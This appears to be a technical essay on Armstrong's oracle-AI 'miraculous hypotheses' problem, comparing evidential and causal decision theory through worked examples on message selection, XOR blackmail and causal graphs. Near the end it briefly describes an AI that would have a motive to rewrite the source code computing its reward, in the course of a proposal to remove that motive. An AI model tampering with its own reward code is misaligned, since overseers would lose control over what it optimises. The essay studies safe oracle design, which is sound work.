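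Armstrong expects low-complexity strings to gain probability if a conscious agent is behind Y. Suppose the AI knows nothing about the sender's tastes and uses the rough rule α = 2^−K, where K is the complexity of y. The odds of a sender over chance are then ε × 2^(l−K). For noise, K is about equal to l, so the odds stay near ε. With ε = 10^−20, a sender becomes more likely than chance when the shortest program is more than about 66 bits shorter than the string. The example's α of 10^−6 corresponds to a K of about 20 bits, so the threshold for the string's length is again 66 + 20 = 86 bits.

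Complexity in this abstract sense is only a rough guide to what a sender would choose. In a programming language that contains no English, the shortest program for "To be or not to be" may be longer than the line. The line is easy to specify only for someone who can refer to *Hamlet*. Laplace's remark about words in use applies here too, because α depends on what the AI believes about possible senders, including what languages they know and what they might want to say. If α is 10^−6, y* is one of at most a million messages that the sender would choose at least that often.

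### The AI's estimates for three messages

The sender hypotheses also have consequences for u, which enter the conditional expectation. Suppose that under chance u averages 0.5 after every message except y1, which contains a useful instruction and raises the average to 0.7. (This y1 is unrelated to the two-bit string of that name in the previous section.) A friendly sender favours y* and would make u equal to 1. An unfriendly sender favours another string, y0, and would make u equal to 0. Each sender has a prior probability of 10^−20 and would send its favourite string one time in a million. For the moment, assume no sender favours y1.

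If R stands for the odds of the relevant sender against chance, then

E(u | Y = y*) = (0.5 + R) / (1 + R) and E(u | Y = y0) = 0.5 / (1 + R).

The next table keeps ε and α fixed and varies only the length of the messages.

| Length of message | R | E(u given y*) | E(u given y0) | E(u given y1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 3.2 × 10^−25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 70 bits (10 characters) | 1.2 × 10^−5 | 0.500006 | 0.499994 | 0.7 |
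| 84 bits (12 characters) | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| 91 bits (13 characters) | 25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| 126 bits (18 characters) | 8.5 × 10^11 | 1 − 6 × 10^−13 | 6 × 10^−13 | 0.7 |

The string y* ranks above y1 once R passes 2/3, just below 86 bits, so the AI ranks the useful message first with 12 characters but y* first with 13. The text of y* does no more good than a string of noise. Its estimated value is high only because y* would reveal that the friendly sender exists.

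### What "correct" means here

Armstrong accepts that the estimate for y* is correct, in that it equals the AI's expected value of u given Y = y*. Under the AI's probabilities, in all but about one in 850 billion of the cases where y* comes out, a friendly sender chose it and u is 1. Reporting 0.5 would misstate what the AI expects and lower its expected reward.

An AI's answer can be correct in this sense even if the AI is wrong about senders. An AI with ε = 10^−40 would calculate odds of 8.5 × 10^−9 for the friendly sender at 126 bits and report about 0.500000004 for y*, which would be just as correct given its own probabilities. Observation is unlikely to settle which AI has the better prior, because the first AI gives Y = y* a probability of about 10^−26 and the second about 10^−38. Neither expects anyone to see the event, let alone score an answer about it.

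A correct estimate does not imply anything about the message's effects, because the estimate also reflects whatever caused the message. This is useful in an ordinary forecast. If y* came out of the random process tomorrow, someone who shared the AI's probabilities would have good reason to expect a very good outcome.

### Why a larger r does not help

Under the reward f_r, the AI names the string with the highest P(Y = y) × Q^r, where Q is E(u | Y = y), so a large r reduces the advantage of likely strings. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 10^−9 to a fault that would make the generator output 126 zeros but have no effect on u. The string of zeros then has a probability of about 10^−9 and a Q of 0.5, whereas y1 has a probability of 1.2 × 10^−38 and a Q of 0.7.

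Without sender hypotheses, the AI would name the string of zeros for any r up to about 198, and y1 for any larger r. The repair would then have worked, but only with a very high power.

With the friendly sender included, y* has a probability of about 10^−26 and an expectation of almost 1. It ranks above the string of zeros once r exceeds about 56. It also ranks above y1 at every value of r, because it has a higher probability and a higher expectation, and raising r widens the gap. f_r is meant to find the string with the highest conditional expectation, which is y*.

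### When senders might choose the useful message too

The assumption that no sender favours y1 is hard to defend, because a useful instruction in plain English is the sort of message someone might want to send. A friendly sender might send it to help, and an unfriendly one to win people's trust. Suppose that each would send y1 with probability 10^−7. At 126 bits, each sender is then about 8.5 × 10^10 times as probable as chance. The two senders are equally probable, so their outcomes of 1 and 0 average to 0.5, and E(u | Y = y1) falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The benefit of the instruction now affects only the twelfth decimal place of the estimate.

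A polite greeting of the same length has no practical use. But if the friendly sender is four times as likely as the unfriendly one to send it, the AI reports 0.8 and so ranks the greeting well above the useful instruction.

More generally, number the possible senders 1, 2 and so on. Sender i has prior probability εᵢ, would send y with probability αᵢ(y), and would bring about the outcome uᵢ. For a long message that senders might plausibly choose,

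E(u | Y = y) ≈ Σ εᵢ αᵢ(y) uᵢ / Σ εᵢ αᵢ(y).

This formula no longer includes chance, so it doesn't depend on what the message would do if the random process had produced it. The ranking of intelligible messages now reflects who would send them. Usefulness can still affect the ranking indirectly, because a friendly sender who needed people to act on its message would choose a useful one. A sender that could make u equal to 1 by itself would have no such need. A useful string that looks like noise, and that no sender would favour, keeps its original estimate.

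The same formula should include people who tamper with the generator, who are much more plausible than aliens. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 10^−9 to a prankster who would send y* one time in a million and would have no effect on u. Once y* appears, the prankster is 10^11 times as probable as the friendly sender, and the estimate for y* drops back to almost exactly 0.5. In a similar reply to Earman's argument from many witnesses, Millican argues that people who report a miracle may have colluded, which is usually more probable than the miracle. The 126 matching bits count as independent witnesses only against the chance hypothesis, because a single prankster could produce all of them.

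This hides the friendly miracle but doesn't restore the information users wanted. If the prankster might also send y1, the AI will report about 0.5 for that message too, even though its instruction would do real good. A real intruder also might not be neutral, since someone able to replace the output of a guarded generator might be able to do other things that affect u. The AI would then rank messages by the character of the likely intruders. The problem arises whenever the most likely explanation of a message is something other than chance that also has a bearing on u, so it doesn't depend on taking aliens or simulations seriously.

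### The optimizer's curse and Pascal's mugging

Searching through many options for the one with the highest estimate can go wrong in a more familiar way, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose 100 options are all worth 0.5, and someone's estimates of them contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will on average be about 0.75, because the search favours options with large positive errors, so whoever chooses that option should expect it to be worth about 0.25 less than estimated.

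The curse depends on errors, and the estimate for y* contains none. By the AI's own probabilities, the average value of u if Y turned out to be y* is exactly what the AI reported. Better forecasting would not change this estimate. Nor would the usual remedy for the curse, which is to move uncertain estimates towards prior expectations, because an AI that conditions correctly has already taken its prior probabilities into account.

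A real system would probably have both problems. With 2^126 strings to search and independent normal errors, the largest error would be about 13 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were only 0.02, the noise string with the largest positive error would appear to be worth about 0.76, enough to beat y1 even without a sender.

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an absurd hypothesis also dominates a calculation. A stranger demands a few dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside this universe to kill an enormous number of people. The victim is almost certain the stranger is lying. But if the threat has a probability of 10^−20 and concerns 10^30 lives, refusing has an expected loss of 10^10 lives, and paying seems the better choice. The threat gets its force from the size of the stakes, which the stranger can raise without limit. Its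 probability stays tiny because an ordinary liar could say the same words.

In Armstrong's problem, u cannot exceed 1, so before anyone knows the value of Y, a sender hypothesis with a probability of 10^−20 can change the expectation of u by at most 10^−20. This hypothesis dominates the estimate for y* because conditioning on y* makes it probable. Limiting the stakes protects a decision-maker from the mugger, but u is already limited in Armstrong's problem, and the AI still reports almost 1 for y*.

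## Whether acting on the estimate is a mistake, and whether evidential decision theory makes it

People who broadcast y* because it has the AI's highest figure would do worse than people who broadcast y1. In the worked example, with 126-bit messages, the AI reports almost 1 for y* and 0.7 for y1. But when people choose a message and send it themselves, u averages 0.5 after y* and 0.7 after y1, so following the AI's ranking costs them 0.2. EDT also ranks options by conditional expectations, which suggests an argument against it:

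1. Given that Y = y*, the expected value of u is almost 1. Given that Y = y1, it is 0.7.
2. EDT ranks options by the expected utility conditional on learning that the agent takes them.
3. EDT therefore tells people to broadcast y*.
4. Broadcasting y* doesn't create a friendly sender. It leaves u at 0.5, whereas broadcasting y1 raises it to 0.7.
5. EDT therefore recommends the worse message.

Step 3 does not follow, because the expectation of almost 1 is conditional on a random process having produced y*. EDT uses the expectation conditional on people broadcasting y*, given everything else they know, including why they are broadcasting it.

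### What people learn by broadcasting y*

*Egan and Agents*, a paper on counterexamples to both decision theories, describes EDT as a rule for using one's total evidence, including any evidence that one's own actions would provide. To apply the rule here, people have to ask how much their own broadcast would tell them about the sender. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the sender exists, after they broadcast y*, are

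ε × P(people broadcast y* | sender) / P(people broadcast y* | no sender).

People broadcast y* because the AI named it, and the AI named it because of its prior probabilities and some arithmetic. This would happen whether or not the sender exists, so the two probabilities are equal and the odds stay at ε, or 10^−20. The expectation of u given that people broadcast y* is therefore 0.5, to about twenty decimal places. It is 0.7 for y1, so EDT recommends y1, and CDT does too.

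When the random process produced y*, the corresponding ratio was 10^−6 to 2^−126, or about 8.5 × 10^31. The ratio was that large because chance so rarely produces y*, whereas people following a recommendation produce it every time.

The mismatch is even clearer in the erasure scheme, because the AI's figures describe cases in which nobody has read its answer, while anyone who acts on the answer has read it.

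The two events are easy to confuse, as Armstrong's own wording shows. In *True answers from AI miraculous hypotheses*, he says he used to describe the scheme as revealing which y a u-maximising AI would choose if it could set Y "magically and undetectably". He still considers this a good informal definition, but warns that it implies a causal relation that isn't in the equations, which identify the y that such an AI would be happiest to learn about.

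A follower of CDT could make the same mistake by treating the AI's figure for y* as the expected effect of broadcasting it. In both cases, the error is to apply a figure for one event to a different event.

### The tickle defence

*An odd decision theory* (Pruss 2025) gives a variant of the smoking lesion in which a gene that causes a horrible death also makes its carriers very likely to choose one flavour of ice cream. Under EDT, it seems that everyone should choose the other flavour, however much they prefer the first, a result Pruss calls silly.

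The tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, applies here as it does to smoking. If carriers and non-carriers who feel the same craving are equally likely to give in to it, the craving is evidence of being a carrier but giving in adds no further evidence, so EDT recommends the flavour that tastes better.

The reply works particularly well for y*. Someone with Pruss's gene has to notice a craving and recognise its strength, which people may fail to do. People who broadcast y* on the AI's advice don't have to introspect, because their reason for choosing it is written in the AI's answer.

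Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject EDT, but in *Functional Decision Theory* they also criticize the statistics in the smoking lesion problem. If everybody followed EDT and knew about the lesion, nobody would smoke, and smoking would have no correlation with the lesion. An agent who believes in the correlation must be relying on data from people who decide in some other way. They recommend that philosophers stop using the problem. The figure for y* has a similar defect when people use it to choose a message, since it describes a generator that does not deliberate.

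### A power that steers the choice

The defence depends on the sender having no hidden influence over what people decide. Suppose instead that an unknown power may be steering them. Let s be the probability that they broadcast y* if the power exists, and p the probability that they do so if it doesn't. After they broadcast y*, the odds that the power exists are about ε × s/p.

With ε = 10^−20, this still makes almost no difference. If the power always succeeds and people would otherwise choose between y* and y1 by tossing a coin, then s is 1, p is 0.5 and the odds rise to 2 × 10^−20. The expectation for y* exceeds 0.7 only if the odds exceed 2/3, so p would have to be below 1.5 × 10^−20. Nobody has grounds to be that sure that they would never choose y* unaided.

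They also couldn't keep such a belief while following EDT. If they were that unlikely to choose y* unaided, choosing it would be very good news, and EDT would recommend it. But knowing that they follow EDT, they would then expect to choose y* unaided, so the choice would no longer be good news and EDT would recommend y1 again.

EDT and CDT do conflict if the power is an ordinary possibility. Suppose it exists with probability 0.5 and, if it exists, makes u equal to 1 whatever people broadcast. People broadcast y* with probability 0.9 if it exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, and they can't detect its influence.

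| | Probability that the power exists, given the choice | u if it exists | u if it doesn't | Expected u, given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast y* | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Broadcast y1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.73 |

EDT recommends y*. CDT recommends y1, which is 0.2 better than y* if there is no power and equally good if there is. With these rates of steering, EDT prefers y* whenever the prior probability of the power is above about 7 per cent.

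Even this conflict arises only if the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 hold for the people making the choice after they have done the EDT calculation, which is hard to arrange. If the calculation settled their choice, they would broadcast y* with or without the power, and the rates would be wrong. The power must therefore act on something that their reasoning doesn't control and that they can't observe, for example by altering the choice after they finish deliberating.

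### Managing the news

David Lewis objected to EDT's verdict in such cases even if the correlation is genuine. *Egan and Agents* quotes his remark that noncausal decision theory "endorses the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news". People who choose y* in the table above give up 0.2 if there is no power and gain nothing if there is one, so the choice only improves their opinion of their prospects.

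Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, constructed a case of news management that the tickle defence can't explain away. An AI that trades on the stock market gives a probability of 0.4 per cent to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest, and who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of these statements is true:

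- There is no scandal, and the AI will pay when it gets the message.
- There is a scandal, and the AI will refuse.

The message explains the whole procedure. An AI that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying has no effect on the scandal. The averages over both possibilities show how bad this is:

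| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that would pay | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| AI that would refuse | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story as "XOR blackmail", after the logical operation "exactly one of the two". In their version, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and the letter asks for $1,000. They point out that a homeowner who follows EDT pays even with perfect knowledge of her own motives. Given the letter, exactly one of "she pays" and "she has termites" is true, so paying would still be evidence that she has no termites, whatever feelings she noticed in advance.

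Richard Jeffrey's proposed repair also fails. He suggested that an agent should choose only a "ratifiable" option, one that still looks best when she supposes that she has settled on it. Paying passes this test, because a homeowner who is sure that she will pay still regards refusing as proof of termites.

Armstrong's problem can take the same form. Suppose an honest predictor knows whether a friendly power exists, and writes to people only if either the power exists and the letter will lead them to broadcast y*, or there is no power and they will broadcast y1 anyway. Suppose the power would bring u to 0.9 after y* and to 1 after y1. After reading the letter, people who follow EDT compare 0.9 for y* with 0.7 for y1 and broadcast y*. Because they respond this way, they receive the letter only when the power exists, and each time u ends up 0.1 lower than if they had broadcast y1.

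EDT's defenders can answer that the trouble begins when the letter arrives. If the trading AI had to adopt a rule for such messages before receiving any, the probability of a scandal would be 0.4 per cent under either rule, and EDT would recommend refusing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, the researcher Abram Demski puts XOR blackmail among the problems of "updatelessness", the idea that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. Adding this idea to EDT would avoid the loss, but it would change the theory. CDT recommends refusing to pay even after the letter has been read, without any such addition.

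### The ostrich and the red light

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Lewis was right about EDT but chose a poor example in Newcomb's problem. Other theories also recommend taking one box, for reasons other than getting good news. One of them is functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that a predictor may also have run. It also recommends refusing to pay the blackmailer. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore looked for a case with no exotic predictor, in which no other theory shares EDT's recommendation.

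John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. The flash is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red too. He forgets everything after each round, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

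Paying can't change the result of the coin toss. To calculate what EDT recommends, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second fair coin, which decides which round's light is bright and which is dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light. Out of 1,000 cases where the first coin lands tails and 1,000 where it lands heads, he would see a dim red light in the following numbers of cases.

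| | Tails | Heads | Probability of torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 900 | 100 | 900/1,000 = 0.9 |
| John pays whenever he sees red | 945 | 145 | 945/1,090 ≈ 0.867 |

Rigging the device adds 45 dim red lights to each column. These extra lights carry no information about the coin, so they weaken the evidence that John will be tortured. EDT recommends paying, because the probability of torture is 0.867 if John pays and 0.9 if he doesn't, and a dollar is a small price for that difference. Yet the captors torture half of those who pay and half of those who don't.

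Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defence doesn't apply to John's case, because what the red light means depends on what he actually does in both rounds, whatever he feels beforehand. They compare him to someone with migraines who gets a warning from a company the day before each attack, and who pays the company to send false warnings too, so that each warning will be less alarming. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false warnings, but it would count learning that one had bought them in the past as good news. John's payment now is evidence that he also paid in the previous round, if there was one.

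Isaacs and Levinstein consider several defenses of EDT. Adding a ratifiability rule would probably change the verdict, but they reject such rules for forbidding every option in some problems. Another defense uses the Relevance Limiting Thesis, a view about memory loss and evidence. On this view, seeing red tells John only that he sees red at least once, and without the second coin the probability of torture is then about 0.84 whether he pays or not. The case includes the bright and dim lights to block this reply. Arif Ahmed, one of EDT's main defenders, prefers to keep the ostrich label for theories that recommend manipulating one's own beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but think John's payment is foolish whatever one calls it.

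A defender of EDT can appeal to updatelessness here too. Before he has seen any light, John gives torture a probability of 0.5 whichever rule he adopts, so under EDT he would adopt the rule that saves the dollar. In both XOR blackmail and the ostrich case, the agent's policy influences which evidence the agent receives, and EDT goes wrong by treating that evidence as fixed. Armstrong's original problem lacks this feature, because people receive the AI's recommendation of y* whatever they intend to do with it.

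### Good actions that look like damage

A miraculous hypothesis can also make a good action look bad. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had struck its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, the agent has been damaged and ought to pay for a reset. EDT may therefore rank the best action below the inferior one.

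Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of the story with dollar amounts. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she must spend $1,000 on a hospital check-up. If she follows EDT and believes that she always takes $1, she will treat taking $100 as proof of a cosmic ray and expect a net loss of $900. So she takes $1, and her belief remains true. A follower of CDT who heard that she takes the $100 only when cosmic rays strike would take it anyway and prove the claim false.

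The belief has to be very firm to have this effect. Let c be the probability of a cosmic ray, and let p now be the probability that she would take the $100 by her own choice. If both are small, the probability of a cosmic ray given that she takes the $100 is about c/(c + p). EDT recommends taking the $100 when this probability is below 0.099, which happens when p is more than about nine times c. If a ray strikes once in a billion decisions, an agent who follows EDT will take the $100 if she thinks there is even one chance in 100 million that she would take it by her own choice.

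For messages, the danger is that people may reject a good but strange instruction. Suppose the operators are convinced that they would broadcast anything as odd as y1 only if an intruder had taken over their systems. Broadcasting y1 would then be evidence of an intruder, so operators following EDT would not send it. Their refusal would also sustain the conviction, since they would never send such a message for a good reason. The corresponding belief about a friendly power undermines itself, because it leads people to choose y*, and choosing y* is then no longer evidence of that power.

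An agent that reasons by logical proof can run into similar trouble without any cosmic rays. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs about what it would receive in each case, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five is worth more, and otherwise takes the ten. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "if it takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". It would then take the five, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this can be proved does have a proof. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five.

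An agent that is certain of its own choice can't use ordinary conditioning to evaluate the alternatives. If it assigns probability zero to taking the ten, the formula for the probability conditional on that action divides zero by zero. The evidential approach therefore requires agents to keep some doubt about what they will do, and in the cosmic-ray case the answer depends on where that doubt comes from.

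### Who ends up richer

The evidentialists' best-known counterattack is to ask people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Isaacs and Levinstein answer that this argument works against EDT in John's case, where those who pay are a dollar or two poorer and no safer. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) presents a case with several successive choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He doesn't think this settles the dispute, since for almost any two theories one can invent a case that favours either.

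CDT also gives seemingly bad advice in some cases. *Egan and Agents* discusses one from the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly confident that only a psychopath would press the button. CDT recommends pressing because Paul currently thinks he is unlikely to be a psychopath. EDT recommends not pressing because doing so would be evidence that he is one. Most people agree with EDT here.

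The paper's solution is a modified EDT with a test for misleading evidence. The agent looks for a fact that affects the outcome and correlates with the action but doesn't causally depend on the action. If the test shows that the correlation would mislead, the agent calculates as if the fact were equally probable whichever action it takes. For the steering power, the agent uses a probability of 0.5 in both rows of the table, so y1 scores higher, 0.85 to 0.75. The solution gives the answers most people want, but it requires the agent to ask what causes what, which EDT was meant to avoid.

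Ahmed describes a case in which an agent bets on the past. P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 does better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so Ahmed argues that CDT must recommend it. But in a deterministic world, taking Bet 1 shows that P is false, so anyone who takes it loses, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* raises the objection that taking Bet 2 in effect makes P true, in which case CDT need not recommend Bet 1.

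### Betting against causal expectations

Several writers have tried to show that following CDT can guarantee a loss. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book, a series of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together guarantee a loss. Schwarz examines a two-stage Dutch book from Ahmed. The agent may press a button in stage 1, and it accepts a bet in stage 2. If it presses, it loses $0.50 overall. If it doesn't press, it gains $0.50 if a predictor foresaw this and loses $1.50 otherwise. An agent following CDT will press, and so accept a certain loss, if it thinks the chance that the predictor predicted it wouldn't press is below 50%. Schwarz notes that CDT also seems to permit not pressing, if the agent is more confident that the predictor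 predicted this.

Demski's argument is the most general. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he claims that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action (its estimate of what would happen if it took that action) differs from its conditional expectation. The two differ for the steering power, where broadcasting y* has a conditional expectation of 0.95 and a causal expectation of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Suppose the rates of 0.9 and 0.1 are correct for an agent that follows CDT, so that it broadcasts y* half the time overall.

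Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers it a contract that pays u − 0.75 if it broadcasts y* and nothing if it doesn't. (If u is below 0.75, the agent pays the difference.) At this point, the agent is only betting on what will happen, so it uses conditional probabilities and values the contract at 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.1. It therefore accepts the contract at a price of 0.05. Then, as part of the decision, the bookmaker offers it 0.01 to take the opposite side of the same contract. The agent now uses causal expectations and values the contract at 0 whether it broadcasts y* (0.75 − 0.75) or y1, so it accepts. The two contracts cancel out, and the agent has lost 0.04 whatever it broadcasts. Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help, because the bookmaker makes it whether or not the agent has accepted the first.

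The argument requires the agent to give the action a positive probability just before it decides, and the bookmaker's profit shrinks towards zero along with that probability. A follower of CDT who is certain of choosing y1 is therefore safe. The bets must also be too small to change the decision. In the cosmic-ray case, a bet generous enough to make the agent take the unusual action would destroy the correlation the bookmaker hoped to exploit.

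Demski doesn't conclude that EDT is right either. He thinks it fails a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which crossing a bridge safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses because of faulty reasoning. An agent that follows EDT and respects logic can prove, by an argument like the one about the five-dollar bill, that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it never crosses, even though crossing for a good reason would have been safe. Demski wants counterfactual expectations to match conditional ones in real situations without being calculated from them, so that the two could differ inside a hypothetical argument such as the proof about the bridge. He hasn't yet constructed a theory that achieves this.

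His argument doesn't count against people who reject the AI's advice about y*. They expect 0.5 both if they cause y* to be sent and conditional on learning that they have sent it, so there is no difference between the two for a bookmaker to exploit. The AI's figure of almost 1 would matter only in a bet on what follows if the random process produces y*, and they can accept that figure for the bet and still broadcast y1.

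## What causal decision theory computes instead

People who choose a message themselves need E(u | do(Y = y)), the expected utility if someone sets Y to y from outside. Let K stand for a hypothesis about hidden influences, such as "there is a friendly sender". If the hypotheses cover everything that might influence both Y and u, the two expectations are

E(u | Y = y) = Σ P(K | Y = y) × E(u | K, Y = y)

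E(u | do(Y = y)) = Σ P(K) × E(u | K, Y = y).

Both formulas average the same outcomes. The second gives each hypothesis the probability it had before anyone saw Y.

In the worked example, the friendly and unfriendly senders each have a prior probability ε of 10^−20, and they make u equal to 1 and 0 respectively, whatever the message. Broadcasting y* is worth (1 − 2ε) × 0.5 + ε × 1 + ε × 0, which is exactly 0.5. Broadcasting y1 is worth (1 − 2ε) × 0.7 + ε, which is only 4 × 10^−21 less than 0.7. The senders add the same ε to both totals, so they give no reason to prefer either message.

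| 126-bit message | Expected u given that Y = y | Expected u if someone sets Y to y |
|---|---|---|
| y*, the friendly sender's favourite | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| y0, the unfriendly sender's favourite | almost 0 | 0.5 |
| y1, if no sender would choose it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| y1, if each sender would choose it one time in 10 million | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A polite greeting that the friendly sender is four times as likely to choose | 0.8 | 0.5 |

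The right-hand column would be the same for 5-bit messages, because the second formula doesn't include the message's length or the sender's tastes. The size of ε hardly matters either. Even if the AI thought a friendly sender was more likely than not, y1 would still beat y*, by 0.2 times the probability that there is no sender.

### The arrow that the intervention removes

The causal graph for this problem has four variables: the sender S (if any), the bits G from the random process, the message Y, and the utility u. S and G both have arrows into Y because either may determine the message. S and Y both have arrows into u. The arrow from Y represents ordinary effects, such as people following the instruction in y1.

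Y therefore carries information about u both through the arrow from Y to u and through the path that runs backwards from Y to S and then forwards to u. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) calls the second pattern a fork. Setting Y from outside removes the arrows from G and S into Y, which breaks the fork. The arrows from Y and S into u remain, so the instruction in y1 still helps and a friendly sender, if there is one, still makes u equal to 1.

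One can also draw the intervention as its own variable. Stern does this for smoking in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, with an "intervention to smoke" that causes the act and is unconnected to the gene. The corresponding variable here is an operator typing the message. Someone who saw y* come out and suspected a sender should drop that suspicion on learning that an operator had typed it.

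Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is misplaced, because it is about whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. If they are right, both camps could use the same formula and differ only in what they condition on.

*Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, a blog post, shows why this isn't quite enough. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to each of two hypotheses. On the first, the intervention and a good outcome each have probability 0.9, and on the second each has probability 0.1. Neither hypothesis makes the good outcome depend on the intervention. But learning of the intervention raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and so raises the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent who conditions on the intervention will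 still act on a correlation that isn't causal. Operators would be in this position if they thought odd broadcasts were more common in worlds with friendly powers.

The post's remedy, taken from an earlier paper by Stern, is to hold each causal hypothesis at its prior probability, as in the second formula above. The post adds that this makes the idea of an intervention redundant. If K already specifies whether a sender exists, ordinary conditioning within each K gives the right answer. Without a sender, the random process produced Y, and the average of 0.7 after y1 is the effect of y1. This also avoids the assumption, surely false, that the operators' choice has no prior causes.

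### What a reader adds

Under a reader hypothesis, an unknown power has no influence over Y but reads the message, and raises u from 0.5 to 1 if the message is a certain string yR. In the graph, the power has an arrow into u but none into Y, so setting Y from outside leaves the path from the message to u intact. The miracle is now an effect of the message, and CDT counts it like any other effect.

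If the reader has a prior probability of 10^−15, broadcasting yR is worth 0.5 + 5 × 10^−16. Without the reader's contribution, yR is worth 0.2 less than y1, so the reader's probability would have to exceed 0.4 for yR to win. But the extra 5 × 10^−16 is enough to decide between messages whose ordinary effects differ in value by less than that, such as two wordings of the same instruction. There are 8.5 × 10^37 strings of 126 bits and only 2 × 10^15 intervals of that width between 0 and 1, so an average interval holds about 4 × 10^22 strings. An AI that must name the single best string may well have to choose among many near-ties, and its guesses about readers could determine its choice.

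CDT therefore protects people from senders but not from readers. The exposure to readers is much smaller, though, because no factor of 2^l multiplies a reader's probability. A reader's contribution can't exceed its prior probability, however long the message. Letting a reader break an exact tie isn't clearly a mistake either, since the people who broadcast yR lose nothing by it. And if an AI's ordinary estimates were off by even a millionth, its errors would be far larger than the reader's contribution.

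Some hypotheses belong to both kinds. One example is a friendly sender that makes u equal to 1 only if y* is broadcast, no matter who sends it. Setting Y to y* gives no evidence that this sender exists, but the sender would still respond to y*, so broadcasting y* has an expected value of 0.5 + 5 × 10^−21 under causal decision theory. The conditional expectation is still almost 1.

To exclude readers from the calculation as well, the designers would need an AI that ignores some effects of the message and counts others. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* tries to formalise this type of goal, following an idea of Chris Olah's. Its example is an AI that maximises its reward signal while ignoring any effect that runs through the source code that computes the reward, so it has no motive to rewrite that code. The designers have to specify which channel the AI should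 ignore, which is feasible for a known piece of source code but much harder for an unidentified reader.

### Getting the causal figure from the AI

The reward for E(u | Y = y) in *true answers from ai* applies when Y = y has happened, whatever caused it. A reward for E(u | do(Y = y)) is harder to write, because there is no outcome to score unless somebody sets Y.

Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, explains the underlying difficulty by distinguishing two ways of supposing something. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, then something, perhaps sabotage, prevented Hitler from using them, since we know he never did. If Germany had succeeded in building them, Hitler would probably have used them. Schwarz notes that no simple formula turns an agent's ordinary probabilities into probabilities of the second kind, which also depend on the laws of nature and on particular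 facts. Supposing in the first way that Y came out as y* leads one to infer a sender, while supposing it in the second way leaves the rest of the world much as it was.

Armstrong says that the AI could find the best message directly if it had some chance of affecting Y, and that this would move the design towards the causal side. He gives no details, but it might work as follows. The AI names a string y and a number q. After an erasure, a device copies y into Y with probability λ, and otherwise the random process fills Y as before. The reward is still I(E) × I(Y = y) × f(q, u).

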